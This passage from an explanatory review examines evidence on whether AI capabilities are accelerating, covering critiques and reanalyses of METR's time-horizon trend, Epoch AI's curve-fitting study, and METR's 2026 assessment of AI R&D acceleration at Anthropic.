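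Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did. But they do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. When they plotted the models' abilities without converting them to human time, the points nearly matched METR's original horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability even where its minutes and hours are misleading.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measures of AI progress, argues that saying progress has doubled in speed assumes each step on the scale is the same amount of improvement, which no existing scale guarantees. Stretching the upper end of a scale leaves every ranking unchanged but makes recent progress look faster. This problem applies to the ECI as much as to METR's horizon, and measuring more models would not fix it. Finding the same acceleration on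 several scales makes it less likely that the acceleration is a quirk of one scale.

Others object to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that 2025 models had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Because the topics of those tasks were publicly known, it argues, a developer could raise its result by training on similar tasks. A commenter replied that this does not undermine a trend that had lasted six years.

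One of the original paper's main authors gave a similar answer in a January post for METR (2026). He had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but considered the slope of the long trend much more important than any one horizon. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so moderate errors in human completion times hardly change that slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on November 29 that allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the task times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

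That defence is weaker for recent growth. A colleague cited in the January post warns that the lengths of most long tasks are only estimates, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. In the five-model example, mistakenly doubling the horizons of the last two models would add 1.2 doublings a year to the estimated rate.

### Whether progress has accelerated

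Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures. For each measure, the analysts fitted the curves to early models, predicted later ones, and repeated this as they added models to the early set. The first fits used as few as four or five points. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

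The best fit to the first three measures was one line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The acceleration also appeared in regular numbered releases, so it is unlikely to result from selecting record-setting models. But the three measures cover many of the same AI models, so they provide weaker evidence than three independent measures would.

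*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1, assuming steady exponential growth. But it found that the data were not enough to tell whether growth was steady or accelerating.

Results from later models have helped settle part of the question. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run pace would give a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By November the best models had reached roughly 40 hours, though on a revised set of tasks. Growth in 2026 was therefore clearly faster than one doubling every seven months, and close to three doublings a year.

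It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again during 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, including scores for unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), it estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest of these would mean almost no acceleration, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the uncertainty the interval describes.

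All the models came from one developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding a few recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Over a short period, a jump looks like a steeper line. In the five-model example, a one-off gain of one doubling halfway through the year adds 1.2 doublings per year to the estimated rate. The difference is large for forecasts because a faster rate adds more every year, while a jump happens only once.

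METR's overall judgement also drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite this report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as the biggest reason they changed their forecasts. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

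In the simplified example, a second year with five more models would narrow the interval for the recent growth rate from 2 doublings either way to about 0.6. That would be enough to tell a doubled pace from one only 1.3 times as fast, but the second year would end around when Lifland and colleagues expect such AI to arrive.
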